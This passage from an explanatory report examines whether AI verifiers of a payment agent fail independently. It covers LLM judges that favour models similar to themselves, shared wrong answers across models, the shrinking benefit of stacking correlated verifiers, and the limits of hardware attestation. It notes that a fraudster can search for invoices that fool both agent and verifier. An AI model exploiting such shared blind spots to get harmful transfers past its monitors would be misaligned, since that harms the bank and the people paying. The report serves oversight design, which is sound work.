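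Researchers had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84, partly because the more similar models were also more accurate. After the researchers corrected for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, but all remained statistically significant. One Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%. The judges were open models from 2024, so the effect may be larger or smaller for current ones.

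Newer evidence is mixed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not identify which one was right.

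*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), by contrast, found that three leading judges from different companies often failed on different items. Their sets of errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. The judges' task is closer to a payment verifier's than answering multiple-choice questions is. When the only answers are "approve" and "reject", two models that are both wrong necessarily give the same answer, so the relevant measure is how often both are wrong. The multiple-choice studies mostly report which wrong answer models choose when both are wrong.

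A small overlap in errors doesn't prove that two judges are independent. If each erred independently on 10% of items, both would be wrong on only about 5% of the items that either got wrong. In the software study by Sion and April, a verifier from another provider found no more faults than one that used the builder's model in a fresh context. The benefit of a different model seems to vary by task, so the company should measure it on invoices.

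#### Adding more verifiers

If one verifier misses 10% of harmful transfers, two independent ones would miss 1% and three would miss 0.1%. Han shows that more errors get through when some are harder to detect than others. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a verifier accepts a particular wrong answer. The share of wrong answers that pass $k$ related verifiers is then $\mathbb{E}[\alpha^k]$, the average of $\alpha^k$ over all wrong answers. This is larger than $\mathbb{E}[\alpha]^k$, the share that independent verifiers would miss, because the errors that pass the early checks are mostly those that fool this kind of verifier.

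In Han's numerical example, half the answers are wrong at the start, each verifier misses 30% of errors on average, and the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer is 0.3. The table shows the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

| Checks that all accept | If errors were independent | With correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
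| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

Verifiers of the same kind may all miss some of the same errors. If they all miss the same 5% of the agent's harmful transfers, at least 0.1% of all tasks end in a harmful payment, however many such verifiers the company adds. Extra checks also reject more honest payments. Han tested the theory only on synthetic data, so the figures illustrate the problem and don't predict any company's losses.

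He recommends verifiers that differ in their model family, their evidence or their method. For payments, a difference in method is the most promising. A program that compares an account number with the supplier list is unaffected by how plausible the invoice sounds. It typically fails because the list is outdated or falsified, which has little to do with a language model's weaknesses. The company could require both the program and a model to approve, although a false entry in the list could still cause both to err if the model also consults it.

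### What attestation could say about independence

The bank might ask for evidence that the agent and verifier don't share weaknesses. Hardware could sign facts about the models' identity, training and test results.

Matching hashes would reveal a shared model, but different hashes prove very little, because two nearly identical copies would also have different hashes. The developer's name isn't reliable evidence either. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

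Property attestation extends the signed report from a program's hash to facts about a model. Laminator (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) runs the measuring program inside a trusted execution environment, whose hardware then signs statements about a model's training data, training process or accuracy. PAL\*M (2026) applies the method to large language models, using confidential virtual machines on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

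A vendor could use such a system to prove that it produced the verifier by fine-tuning a particular base model on a particular dataset. If the agent had the same base model, the bank would have a good reason to expect shared errors. But the vendor must run the training inside the protected environment, so it can't add this evidence later for an existing model. Two vendors can also have completely different dataset hashes even if they trained on largely the same web pages. Even with proof that their training was entirely separate, two accurate models could still fail on the same questions.

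*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) runs a model and a benchmark together in a trusted execution environment. The hardware signs the score along with the identities of the model and the benchmark. The model's owner keeps the weights secret from the auditor, who keeps the questions secret from the owner. Imamura's system has a similar name but audits source code instead of a model's behaviour.

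This method could produce the most useful evidence for the bank. An audit firm would collect harmful transfers that the agent itself had prepared, and an attested program would count how many the verifier approved. If the verifier approved none of 300, the bank could conclude with 95% confidence that it misses less than about 1% of harmful transfers of that kind. But if the agent prepares a harmful transfer in only 2% of tasks, the firm needs about 15,000 tasks to collect 300 cases, which is 50 working days of this company's invoices. A new version of the agent may also make different mistakes. The firm could collect cases faster by deliberately attacking the agent, but those cases might not resemble its ordinary errors.

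As with audits of source code, the bank must choose the test in advance. Even then, the conclusion applies only to transfers similar to those in the test. A fraudster can try new invoices until he finds a kind that deceives both models, and the signed score will remain valid while he uses it.

None of these statements certifies independent judgement, because independence depends on the verifier, the agent and the cases they handle together, not on the verifier's weights alone. At most, the hardware could sign a statement that a verifier with one hash approved a certain number of the harmful transfers that an agent with another hash had prepared. The bank would have to decide whether next month's invoices will resemble those cases.
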